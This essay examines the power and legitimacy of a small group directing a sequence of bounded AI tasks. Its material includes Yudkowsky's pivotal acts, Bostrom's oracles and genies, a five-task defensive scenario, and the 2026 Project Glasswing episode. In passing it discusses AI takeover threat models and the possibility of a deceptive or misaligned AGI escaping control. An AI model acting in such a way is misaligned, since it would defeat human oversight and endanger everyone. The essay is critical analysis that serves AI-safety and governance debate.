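# Power and legitimacy of the small group directing a decisive sequence of AI tasks

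## How directing a series of bounded AI tasks gives power to its directors

Task-directed AI is a proposed kind of advanced AI that carries out limited goals one after another, as its users supply them, and makes no long-term plans of its own. It appeals to AI safety researchers because a system that finishes a job and stops looks easier to control than one that pursues an open-ended aim across the whole world. But people still have to choose, order and approve the tasks, and decide how to use the results. These people are the directors. If a series of tasks can together settle a question of world importance, such as who may build advanced AI, the series is a decisive sequence, and its directors hold a power that isn't apparent from any single task.

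Writers on AI risk disagree about whether a small group should be allowed to use such power, whether one government or several states should direct the work instead, and whether anyone should plan for it at all. They disagree partly about engineering and partly about who has the right to rule.

### Tasks, oracles, genies and sovereigns

The idea comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) described an artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people), that carries out short-term goals its users identify and does no strategic planning of its own. In the running example, a person asks the AGI to paint every car on Earth pink. A safe AGI would do so without painting everything that might conceivably be a car,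 running over bystanders, choosing a cheaper poisonous paint, or leaving behind machines that keep reproducing after the job is done. It should also stop on command and ask before it takes on new resources.

An AI could meet every requirement on Yudkowsky's list and still paint all the world's cars pink, though their owners never asked for it. The user who gave the order would have overruled every car owner, even though the AI stayed within its limits. No item on the list concerns the owners, but it would be unfair to fault the list for that, since it is preliminary and its purpose is technical.

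Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy fully by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. Its example is the sorcerer's apprentice from the Disney film, who orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores an outcome U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and U = 0 if not. Although this goal has a place, a deadline and a top score, a broomstick that maximises the expected value E[U] has reason to keep pouring and flood the workshop, because it can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full (its camera might be faulty) and each extra bucket slightly raises the probability. If the rule is instead to accept any plan with E[U] ≥ 0.95, the broomstick can find such a plan, carry it out and stop. That plan could still flood the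 workshop along the way, so designers would also need to limit side effects, and the same restraint would have to hold in every subprocess of the AI.

If designers can solve those problems, they may be able to use a weaker machine. Yudkowsky points out in *Limited AGI* that an AI with only limited jobs to do may need only limited material and cognitive powers. Limiting the machine's powers doesn't cap the number of jobs it is given, or what a person can assemble from the results.

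In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already distinguished three types of advanced AI. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives. Yudkowsky's task-directed AI is a genie. An oracle could give step-by-step instructions for whatever a genie would have done, so limiting an AI to answering questions does not much reduce what its owner can get from it. For Bostrom, the real difference is in the precautions each type allows. People can confine an oracle and may be able to limit a genie's ambitions, but they can do neither with a sovereign.

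On those grounds alone, an oracle would be the safest choice and a sovereign the worst, but Bostrom also considers who would hold power. An oracle that works exactly as intended would be a source of immense power and could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, and this power "might be illegitimate and it might not be used for the common good". Bostrom adds that the rules about which questions people ask, in which sequence, and how they report and spread the answers could matter greatly. A genie would give its controller the same sort of power. By contrast, designers could build a sovereign so that no person or group had special influence over the outcome.

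Having people direct each task helps protect the public from the AI, but it also exposes the public to those directors. In *Superintelligence 15*, her reading-group notes on the chapter, Katja Grace describes human oversight and an AI's own pursuit of goals as substitutes, since an AI needs to direct itself less when people direct it more. The directors of a genie are also tempted to abuse their power for longer than the builders of a sovereign. They face the temptation with every order, while the builders face it mainly during development, before they have much power to abuse.

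Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether a project could gain one depends on how long its lead is and how fast the technology advances. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, and found that the leading country was between one month and five years ahead of the next. Leads of that size may not matter when progress is steady, but Bostrom gives an example in which a six-month lead does. Two projects reach human-level AI six months apart. Each then needs nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month twelve, three months before the follower's AI does most of the work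 of improving itself.

Bostrom also measures the size of a winning project by how many people's desires control the design, rather than by budget. The corresponding figure for a task-directed AI is the number of directors, which could be very small. The directors of a decisive sequence might need a shorter lead than Bostrom's definition implies, since they need only enough advantage to settle one question.

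### Five defensive tasks

Suppose a company or government agency has a task-directed AI well ahead of everyone else's. Its directors fear that another developer will soon build an AI that nobody can control. Over a year, they give their own AI five jobs that all appear defensive.

| Task | Where the AI stops | What the directors still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in a listed set of widely used software | A report after thirty days | Whose software is on the list; who receives the report, and how soon |
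| Secure a named group of networks | The networks pass an agreed test | Whose networks come first; how long everybody else waits |
| Map the world's AI chips | An inventory of large data centres, accurate to an agreed margin | Who sees the map; whether it covers the directors' own sites |
| Design a monitoring system | A blueprint for detecting large AI training runs | Which runs to forbid; who reads the alarms; who is exempt |
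| Plan its installation | A schedule, a budget and a list of the parties whose cooperation it needs | Whether those parties may refuse, and what happens if they do |

Every entry in the middle column has an end. The right-hand column shows the directors' power, which begins with choosing the tasks. The directors chose tasks about chips and training runs rather than, say, vaccines because of a plan that exists only in their heads and papers, not in the AI's instructions.

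The directors' power depends partly on the order of the tasks. If they help every country secure its networks before they map the chips, other governments are well defended when the mapping begins. If they secure only their own networks first, the mapping gives them a list of rivals who are still exposed. Timing also matters. If the directors send a flaw report to the software's maintainers the same afternoon, it protects everyone who uses the software. If they hold it back for six months, only they know where everyone else is weak, even though the AI did the same work and stopped at the same moment.

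The directors also decide how to use the results. They could give the blueprint to one government, or to an international inspectorate that applies it to all developers, including the directors themselves. They could also keep it, finish the system in private and present it to the rest of the world as already settled. If they do that, a few people end the year knowing where anyone could build advanced AI, able to see who is trying, and holding a plan to stop them. If they instead publish the flaws, share the map and give the blueprint away, they end the year with little more power than they had at the start. The AI produces the same five outputs in both cases, so the limits on its tasks cannot explain the difference.

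As a safeguard, Bostrom considers an oracle that refuses any question if it predicts that answering would have catastrophic consequences. This would be less effective against a sequence like this one, because all five jobs would probably pass if the AI checked each separately. To check the whole sequence, the AI would have to predict how its directors intend to use the results over several years and judge whether that use is acceptable. That would restore much of the long-range judgement that a task-directed AI was meant to do without.

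The directors could still fail. Turning a plan for installing monitors into a working network has traditionally required the cooperation of officials, engineers, soldiers and foreign governments, who can refuse. How far AI could replace them is uncertain. The same uncertainty lies behind the fear of AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power by using AI for work that once needed many human supporters.

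### Two meanings of "pivotal act"

Discussions of such sequences often use the term "pivotal act", which has drifted far from its original definition. Yudkowsky introduced it for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a forum post about the drift, quotes the original entry, which marks the term as "guarded". Yudkowsky expected that people whose favourite project turned out to matter less than they had hoped would be tempted to stretch the term, arguing that the project was still relevant in some roundabout way.

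The entry therefore excludes anything that only adds to a large pool of good influences. An AI that could only identify which mathematical statements are provable would not qualify, because mathematics is just one of many things that help alignment research. An AI that turned human researchers into software, giving them decades or centuries of unhurried work on alignment, would qualify, because researchers could not exist in that form without it.

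"Pivotal act" commonly means one actor's use of AI to stop all others from building dangerous AI, and this report uses the term that way from here on. Yudkowsky's definition requires a good outcome. A group that halted every rival project and then ruled badly forever would have carried out a pivotal act in the common sense, but something close to the opposite in Yudkowsky's. Calling an act pivotal in the common sense is therefore no argument for it. The post objects in particular to people who apply the term to a delay of a few years or decades. One reply to it grants that a delay could count, provided the actor also has a plan for turning the extra years into a lasting good result.

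### Ability, right and answerability

Arguments about decisive sequences often confuse three questions. The first is who is able to decide. This is a factual question, and the answer is whoever controls the AI, the computers it runs on and the results. The second is who has the right to decide. This is a question of legitimacy, the right to exercise power over others, which is different from being able to exercise that power and from being widely accepted. The third is who must answer for the decision. This is a question of accountability, which depends on whether the directors have to explain themselves to someone who can reverse what they did or penalize them.

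The answers can differ. A parliament might have the right to direct the tasks but lack the AI to carry them out. A company's executives might have to answer to shareholders for all the money they spent on the five tasks, but to nobody for how the monitoring affected people abroad.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri draws a related distinction between legitimacy and alignment, an AI's reliability in doing what the people in charge of it intend. For Abiri, alignment concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, and legitimacy concerns what gives anyone the right to set them. Abiri uses "legitimacy" for what the public believes rather than for the right itself, but the distinction holds in either sense. Even if an AI does exactly what its directors intend, they may not have been entitled to decide that on everyone's behalf.

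Consent is the most demanding of the grounds that philosophers have offered for a right to rule. In *Second Treatise on Government* (1690), Locke starts from people who are by nature free and equal in power, and concludes that no one can be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent". People who agree to form a community accept the decisions of its majority, but those who stay outside keep the freedom they had. On this view, a unanimous vote among the directors binds only the directors.

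Nobody can obtain the separate consent of eight billion people, and fair procedure, the obvious substitute, can govern how power is used without justifying who holds it. Abiri illustrates this with Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like panel that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Review by the board can make moderation less arbitrary, but it doesn't justify Meta's having so much power over public speech. Likewise, a laboratory that set up a scrupulous committee to approve each AI task would still not have justified its own power to direct those tasks.

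People who would let a small group act in an emergency mostly appeal to good results. Locke also gives results a place, but he holds that a government has power in trust, to serve the people, who may take it back if the government abuses that trust. Directors whose sequence of tasks left nobody able to take power back would fail this condition even if they governed kindly. This is why the duty to hand the future back, which Nate Soares of MIRI attaches to decisive action, is important for those who defend such action.

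Freedom from arbitrary power is an even stricter ground, and Philip Pettit is its best-known modern defender. On his definition, as quoted and criticised in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, one person has dominating power over another to the extent that they have the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. The capacity is enough, even if nobody uses it. In *Freedom as Antipower*, Pettit rejects defining freedom as mere noninterference because that leaves room for a benign dictatorship. People who keep their liberties only while the ruler stays well disposed are not free, and fixing this takes an external check rather than the ruler's self-restraint. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* replies that bare capacity may be far too broad a test, since any stranger strong enough to rob you would count as dominating you. This objection is serious for muggers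 but much weaker for a group with lasting control over who may build AI anywhere, because that group would hold its capacity over everybody for as long as it liked.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic made a choice of this kind on a small scale when it decided against general release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic instead provided the model for defensive work to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

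Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) supports the restriction, and few people would want everyone to have such a tool on the first day. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* focuses on who drew up the access list. It observes that Anthropic decided it should make that choice itself.

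The work resembles the first of the five tasks above, and the company likewise kept the decisions about whose software to work on, in what order and how soon. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the criterion that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion is sensible, but Anthropic both wrote it and judged who met it. In its April announcement, though, the company suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term.

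According to The Next Web, an official told the Wall Street Journal in late April that the White House opposed a plan to widen access from roughly 50 organisations to 120, citing the risk of misuse and a shortage of computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that computing power was not a constraint and that talks about further access were collaborative.

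On June 12 the government went much further with two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national. To comply, the company had to switch both off for every customer. In one evening, control over who could use the models had passed from the company to the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. The company believes this order did not meet that standard. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

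Project Glasswing was not a decisive sequence. It did not settle who may build advanced AI, and Anthropic's lead was short. Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months. Sixteen days after the April announcement, OpenAI released a less capable security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in a programme open to thousands of vetted defenders. The Next Web reports that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery.

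## The case for a small team taking decisive action

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, it expected other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months. The main argument for letting a small team act alone starts from a lead of roughly that length, but supposes that the next project's AI could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect AGI to end in ruin. It has four premises:

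1. An AGI that doesn't do what its makers intend could kill everyone.
2. Soon after one project can build AGI, several others will be able to, and at least one will build it unsafely if nothing stops it.
3. Persuasion and regulation will not stop every project in time.
4. No weak AI can stop them either.

Whoever first has an AI that is powerful and safe enough must therefore use it to end the acute risk period, the time when some actor could cause a global catastrophe by building unsafe AI.

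People who argue for a small team taking decisive action appeal to necessity rather than claiming that engineers have a right to rule. If the only alternative is that everybody dies, it is hard to object that the team never asked permission.

### A danger that several projects could cause

Yudkowsky thinks that an AI far more intelligent than people would need only an ordinary connection to the outside world, such as the internet, to gain power that no longer depended on human help. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he thinks nobody would survive the first serious failure with such an AI. He therefore sets a low standard for success, and would accept an AGI that could carry out the decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

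Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave anonymous personal opinions on the arguments in Yudkowsky's list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. One of the claims they agreed with most was that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. Alignment researchers are more likely than most people to believe this, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is true. Their answers do show that people can accept the danger and still reject his conclusion, as most of the eight did.

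Yudkowsky thinks the danger spreads because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world, five others could too. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the problem, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues that this requires only the modest assumption that, if fifty large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one of them would. If each company independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With five companies, it falls to about 23%. The result depends heavily on the number of companies and on the assumption that they decide independently, though a law or a chip shortage would affect all of them at once.

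Yudkowsky had thought that significantly delaying AI would take an effort on the scale of the Second World War, which he didn't expect governments to make. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that the supply of advanced chips depends on a single maker of lithography machines, the Dutch company ASML. Yudkowsky conceded that cooperation on the scale of the First World War might be enough to control AI chips.

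### Regulation and gain-of-function research

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes planning for pivotal acts, suggested that a leading company could demonstrate its AI to influential outsiders, who would then help to regulate the technology. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. The world had not banned this research despite plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. He argued that a ban should have been easier than a ban on AGI, because people know what a plague looks like and nobody stands to make a fortune from gain-of-function work, whereas the worst problems in AI are hard to notice and the commercial incentive is enormous.

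Another participant in the discussion noticed a weakness in the comparison. A dangerous virus mainly threatens individuals, but an AI able to overthrow a government threatens the government itself, so officials have a stronger reason to act. The US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how fast a government can move against a company on its own territory, but it is much weaker evidence about projects abroad.

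Wentworth also thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of carrying out a pivotal act by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after counting how other actors would react. He was right to insist on a comparison, since a list of the drawbacks of acting alone doesn't show that anything else would work better. But his estimate implies that joint action has at most a 1% chance of success, because two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100 and no probability exceeds 1. If acting alone had a 10% chance, joint action would have at most 0.1%. Wentworth offered no calculation to support a figure that low. His estimate also covers only whether somebody carries out the act, not how well things go afterwards.

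He later partly conceded the point, saying he should probably lose some credit as a forecaster because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping work on AI capabilities over the previous year. He added that there was still no ban and that one didn't look likely. Even a small concession matters when the original estimate is so extreme. If the chance of joint action rises from 0.5% to 2%, the advantage of acting alone shrinks to a quarter of what it was.

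Even willing governments might be too slow. In the discussion of Soares's *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), a defence of decisive action by a small group, Bensinger warned that there might be only one to five years between the first AI that matches top scientists and the point when human scientists can no longer keep up. He thought most hopes for regulation needed something more like fifty years. One reader replied that fifty was too pessimistic, and cited the nuclear and biological weapons agreements of 1972, which came about twelve years after strategists worked out the main ideas behind deterrence. The New START treaty took about two years to negotiate. The reader concluded that two states could agree on arms control, with monitoring, in less than five years.

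A treaty that takes four years would fit into a five-year window but not a one-year window. Negotiators could also start before the window opens, so early warning matters as much as the length of the talks. Neither side can show that its estimate of the window's length is right, and the case for acting alone is much stronger if the window is one year than if it is five.

### Why a weak AI would not be enough

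Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". An AI would build microscopic machines to find and destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he does not advocate this. He uses it to illustrate how powerful an AI would need to be to stop every other project, though he considers it a mild overestimate. A researcher with a new idea for aligning AI can then ask whether it would work on a system that powerful.

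He chose an example he could disown because he thinks no known pivotal act can be respectably proposed. That may be a sensible tactic, but it makes the problem of consent worse, since the public can't approve or reject acts that nobody will describe.

A weak act would be a task that stops all other projects but that an AI could do while being too weak to cause harm. Yudkowsky argues that none exists, because people could probably do such a task already. They can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. So the AI must do something that its users couldn't have worked out on their own. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one doesn't prevent another company from destroying the world six months later.

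Yudkowsky argues that the abilities an AI needs for one very hard job will serve for others too, much as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. If he is right, bounded tasks give less protection than they seem to. He also holds that no output simple enough for people to check would be powerful enough to save the world. For example, nobody can read a long DNA sequence and foresee everything the resulting protein will do. The directors would choose and approve the task, but they would have to trust the AI about how it was done. One of the DeepMind researchers disagreed, arguing that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

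The argument has a gap. Some jobs are beyond people today because they take too many hours of skilled work, not because they need superhuman insight. A narrow AI that could read every shipping record and satellite image might let a few inspectors keep track of the world's data centres, if governments let them in. Several of the DeepMind team made the related points that narrow AI could help people cooperate and that cooperation might end the danger without any dangerous AI. Others agreed with Yudkowsky about weak systems only on the assumption that cooperation fails. His fourth premise therefore depends heavily on his third. If cooperation is hopeless, the team has to overpower everyone who resists, and that takes a very powerful AI.

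A reader of Critch's objections asked what the team would do the day after it burned the chips, when every government would treat it as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories. The AI would need to hold off all the world's armed forces, and the team might have to govern, or control those who did. Another participant replied that destroying the chips would not count as a pivotal act unless something also stopped people from making new ones, and that mass persuasion by AI might avoid a war. Both replies make the act larger. Destroying a stock of chips is a task that ends, but the directors would have to keep preventing new production, and keep the power to do so, for as long as the danger lasted.

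### The team that MIRI had in mind

In 2017 MIRI set out how task-directed AI fitted into its thinking, working backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity is unlikely to choose such a future well in a hurry and therefore needs stable time to think. To get that time, somebody must first end the acute risk period, which takes a powerful new technology. The most likely source is an AGI that safely automates "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks". Those tasks are a decisive sequence, and the AGI should have only the capabilities they require. The project that builds it needs a long enough lead to spend time on safety. MIRI's *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* adds that most of this described what humanity probably needs to do, rather than MIRI's own plan.

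This argument doesn't require the team to be small, and MIRI allowed that the developer could be anything from a start-up to a large multinational collaboration. The pressure to keep the team small comes from the need for secrecy. In a 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky imagined a company in which 150 people knew the key ideas. He thought some of them would let things slip over a beer and others would copy the code once a crisis became visible.

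In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017 and published by MIRI five years later, Yudkowsky (2022) lists six things such a project would need: trustworthy command, the ability to keep research unpublished, strong security against theft and leaks, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset applied to alignment, and sufficient resources. He grades effort on each from "token" up to "unrealistic". As Bensinger reads him, a project that is adequate on all six has a real chance of success, and one that falls short on any has almost none.

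Trustworthy command is the condition that matters most for legitimacy. It means that the people with legal and practical control of the project's work, including a running AGI, can be trusted with it. None of the other five conditions gives anyone outside the project the power to remove or overrule those people, so the public would depend on their character and on the judgment of whoever vouched for them. In 2018 Yudkowsky named two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, whom he would be more or less content to see given "the keys to the universe", and he expected them to hand the keys back later. Bensinger's colleagues might find that reassuring, but people who have never heard of either man have no particular reason to.

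The standards also narrow the argument's conclusion that whoever first has a safe enough AI must act, because in 2017 MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions. When Soares advised leading developers to aim for the pivotal act that was easiest to align, one reader objected that such an act takes exceptional judgment, and that people who race to build AGI have already shown that they lack it. This objection is difficult for MIRI to answer because, by its own account of the danger, the people most likely to be able to act are the ones whose judgment it trusts least.

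### Soares's answer to the charge of illegitimacy

Soares accepts much of the complaint that a small group should not control humanity's fate. He would prefer that a healthy, competent worldwide collaboration manage the arrival of AGI, and he supports more modest efforts to coordinate. Since no such collaboration exists, he thinks the job falls to whoever is closest to the danger when it comes. He doubts that a committee would design the future well, but he also calls it morally imperative that no small part of humanity directly decide how the future goes.

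Soares separates two jobs that people often conflate: ending the immediate danger and deciding what to do with the future. The team does the first, makes no lasting decisions, and leaves the second to a process that allows for moral growth. To show why permanent decisions would be a disaster, he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals in place two thousand years ago. The same objection applies to a company, a nation or all of present-day humanity. He also doesn't think an immediate, binding worldwide vote on every aspect of the future would work.

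This answers the charge that the team would impose its own values, but it does less to explain who authorised the team or who could stop it. In Soares's account, the team judges when the danger has passed and which process is healthy enough to receive the decision. In Locke's theory, the people could take power back from rulers who betrayed their trust, but nobody outside this team could do so unless the team chose to let them. The team also can't avoid every lasting decision. Destroying chips or closing laboratories would change which countries and companies are strong when the handover comes.

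Soares is fairly optimistic that a team that solved alignment would do the right thing. If there were no risk of somebody destroying the world tomorrow, people could take as much time as they needed, and science has a good record on hard problems. Alignment researchers have already thought about how to pass the decision on, and he finds the problem less tricky than it sounds. He also thinks anyone competent and sane enough to end the danger safely is more likely than most people to want to give the power away.

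The first of these reasons is the strongest. The last rests on his impression of people he knows, who did not have such power when they told him how they would use it. Skill at aligning an AI also does not guarantee restraint in using one, since a laboratory might have superb engineers and an owner who overrules them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition and the long reflection

Soares avoids recommending a particular process in the essay's main text because he has found that many readers see any such proposal as another faction's opinion about the future. There are two well-known candidates for such a process.

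In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wished they were. Someone who asks for a glass of water, not knowing that it is poisoned, doesn't really want that glass, and Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to everything people want. The AI would act where these improved wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

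Soares suspects it would make little or no difference whether an AI applied this procedure to him alone or to all of humanity, because his improved wishes would probably include respect for everyone else's. If that were true of everybody, it would hardly matter who directed the tasks. But it might not be true of a nationalist or a religious zealot, even if it is true of Soares, and it would be hard to check beforehand.

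The procedure is also far beyond present engineering. In the discussion under *Six Dimensions*, Yudkowsky rates it as much harder than training an AI to accept correction, so MIRI left it until after the acute risk period. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suspects that the order should be reversed, because what an agent wants may have a fairly short mathematical description, while the word "undesirable" in an instruction such as "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is enormously complex to define. If Kosoy is right, there is much less technical reason for a period of task-directed AI, and so much less reason to give a few directors such power.

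The philosopher Toby Ord describes the long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020) as a period that begins once humanity is safe from existential catastrophe, in which people themselves consider what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. It could last for centuries. Soares would like it to be no longer than necessary, and thinks it might take little calendar time if aligned AIs or human minds running on computers did much of the work.

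These proposals would put different demands on the directors. To run coherent extrapolated volition, they would have to decide whose wishes count and how the AI should improve those wishes, and after that they could in principle step aside. A long reflection would let living people change their minds as they went, but someone would have to prevent dangerous AI from being built until it ended. If the original team did this, a process meant to protect humanity's freedom to choose would keep a few people in power for its whole duration.

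### Who judges that the AI is safe enough

Under this argument, a team should act once its AI is safe enough, which leaves the team to judge its own work. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) argues that no small group could be justifiably confident that it had found every hidden problem. A careful team would therefore never switch the AI on, making the plan pointless, and a team that did switch it on would be reckless. Dai was criticising MIRI's plan of around 2013, which involved an AI with a much broader mandate, but the dilemma also applies to a powerful task-directed AI. Dai adds that most of the world, if properly informed, would not have trusted MIRI or any similar group with the job.

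Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued the other side, though he estimated that about a quarter of his argument was devil's advocacy. He told Dai that, as he understood it, the pitch had always been that this plan was very bad but every other plan was worse. A large international project could miss the same hidden problems, and its key people could seize the same power. If the project paused for global agreement, somebody else would build the AI first.

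Byrnes is right that listing a plan's faults doesn't show whether it is worse than the alternatives. But his defence depends almost entirely on the claim that nothing else will work in time. The danger of unaligned AGI and the likelihood that several projects will build it support a treaty as much as a pivotal act. The argument for preferring the small team depends on a forecast that governments will fail and a judgment that this team can recognise a safe AI and be trusted to use it. The DeepMind researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky on roughly this point. They agreed that somebody has to end the acute risk period but rejected the idea that a small group must do it in a single dramatic action, and one of them thought that cooperation among Western laboratories might be enough.

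Much of this argument was made at MIRI, which now says that alignment is not on track to be solved in time and wants all AI development to stop until it is solved. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence too soon.

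## The case against planning to act alone

A team that meant to stop every other AI project would need years to hire people, raise money and work alongside the laboratories it planned to overpower. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch argues that this preparation does harm even if the team never acts. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if one group builds it safely while other projects carry on, one of those projects will probably build it unsafely. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about what a company should do about these risks.

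### Harm before anybody acts

Critch objects to plans for shutting down other projects "forcibly", by which he means any method that violates, or threatens to violate, norms about private property or public communication, even if nobody gets hurt. For example, a team might hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, send out tiny robots to find and wreck AI hardware, or demonstrate such a power and tell competitors to close "or else". Critch also includes machine-written media campaigns that get competitors closed by legal means, so his definition of force would cover the mass persuasion that some people suggest as a way to avoid a war.

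An organisation with such a plan needs staff who at least tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expects these people to be poor at working in good faith with neighbouring institutions, which would then stop wanting to help. He also expects trouble inside the organisation, because "us against the world" may hold a few friends together but weakens as the team grows, colleagues no longer know one another and people leave for other employers. A new recruit who questions the plan starts to look like someone who might betray it.

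This is awkward for the project MIRI described, which needs both secrecy and extraordinary care. Yudkowsky feared that some of the 150 people who knew a company's key ideas would leak them. But if managers treat disagreement as a security problem, they will hear less of it and may miss a warning that the AI isn't safe.

If the team gets a powerful AI, Critch expects its members to feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. This suggests that a real team would be too willing to use its AI, since its members would have joined in order to act, whereas the careful team in Wei Dai's dilemma never dared to switch its AI on.

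The plan also affects other laboratories, which find out about it because staff change jobs and talk. They then expect whoever finishes first to take away their say over the future and their chance to try their own theories of how to make AI safe. They may also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and injure people nearby. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that they would worry about the attacker destroying the world by mistake, and would become more desperate to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. The plan would then give every other laboratory a reason to speed up, even though it was meant to end the race.

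Critch predicts these harms but doesn't describe an organisation that adopted such a plan and suffered for it, and several of the harms depend on the plan becoming known. A handful of people who kept the plan secret wouldn't frighten anyone, but they would find it hard to recruit the hundreds of engineers that a leading AI project needs. If the secret came out late, competitors would have good reason to assume the worst.

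### From "someone must stop them" to "we must stop them"

Critch had heard dozens of people make the same argument for pivotal acts. They argued that AGI is dangerous and that other projects will eventually build it unsafely, so the first group with a safe AGI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch accepts the two premises. Some of these people were joking about melting the chip factories, but at least a dozen stood by the argument when he pressed them. He was relieved to find that the successful laboratories did not seem to believe it.

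Critch thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises show that somebody has to stop the unsafe projects, but not that it has to be the company that owns the AGI. The second premise usually describes what happens if the leading *group* allows other projects to continue. Critch would replace "the leading group" with "the world", because the original wording implies that one company should make a decision that belongs to everyone.

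His alternative is for a company to show influential outsiders what its AI can do, so that they help to regulate it. This is the proposal Wentworth answered with the example of gain-of-function research. The company needn't wait for AGI, since it will probably develop other surprising abilities on the way. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview was roughly this sort of demonstration. But the US order of June 2026 dealt only with access to two later models, which falls far short of an agreement on who may build what.

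Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to shut AI down by destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country building one unsafely. His example is a non-nuclear device that disables electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, which would be much better than explosives or brainwashing campaigns. He calls this proposal Idea A, for "alright", and distinguishes it from Idea B, for "bad", which is that AGI developers should plan to build such weapons themselves. Their plans would frighten competitors, and they would have to rely on an AGI to carry out or prescribe an invasion of other people's property, even though the AGI might be deceptive or misaligned in ways nobody understood.

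A fire brigade is a fair comparison. A town may want people who are allowed to break down doors without wanting a local building firm to appoint itself to the job and practise on other builders' doors. But a fire brigade has a charter, a budget and someone who can dismiss its chief, and Critch leaves such arrangements open. An emergency power to destroy the world's AI hardware would make any holder very powerful, whether or not it was a company, and he doesn't specify who should hold it.

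One reader objected to Critch that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who talk about pivotal acts usually picture a world in which most institutions don't share their fear, and telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't get the United Nations to care. The reader agreed with Critch about the drawbacks of acting alone, but said his opponents had not committed a fallacy and were just more pessimistic about persuading anybody. The reader seems right, because although Critch found a real gap in the short version of the argument, Yudkowsky's longer version fills it with his third premise, that persuasion and regulation will fail.

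Wentworth complained that Critch never compared the two routes' chances. Critch answered that people who examine only the act ignore the effects of intending it beforehand, and that nobody can build a project capable of such an act without causing fear along the way. His answer identifies what the comparison should include, but he doesn't make the comparison.

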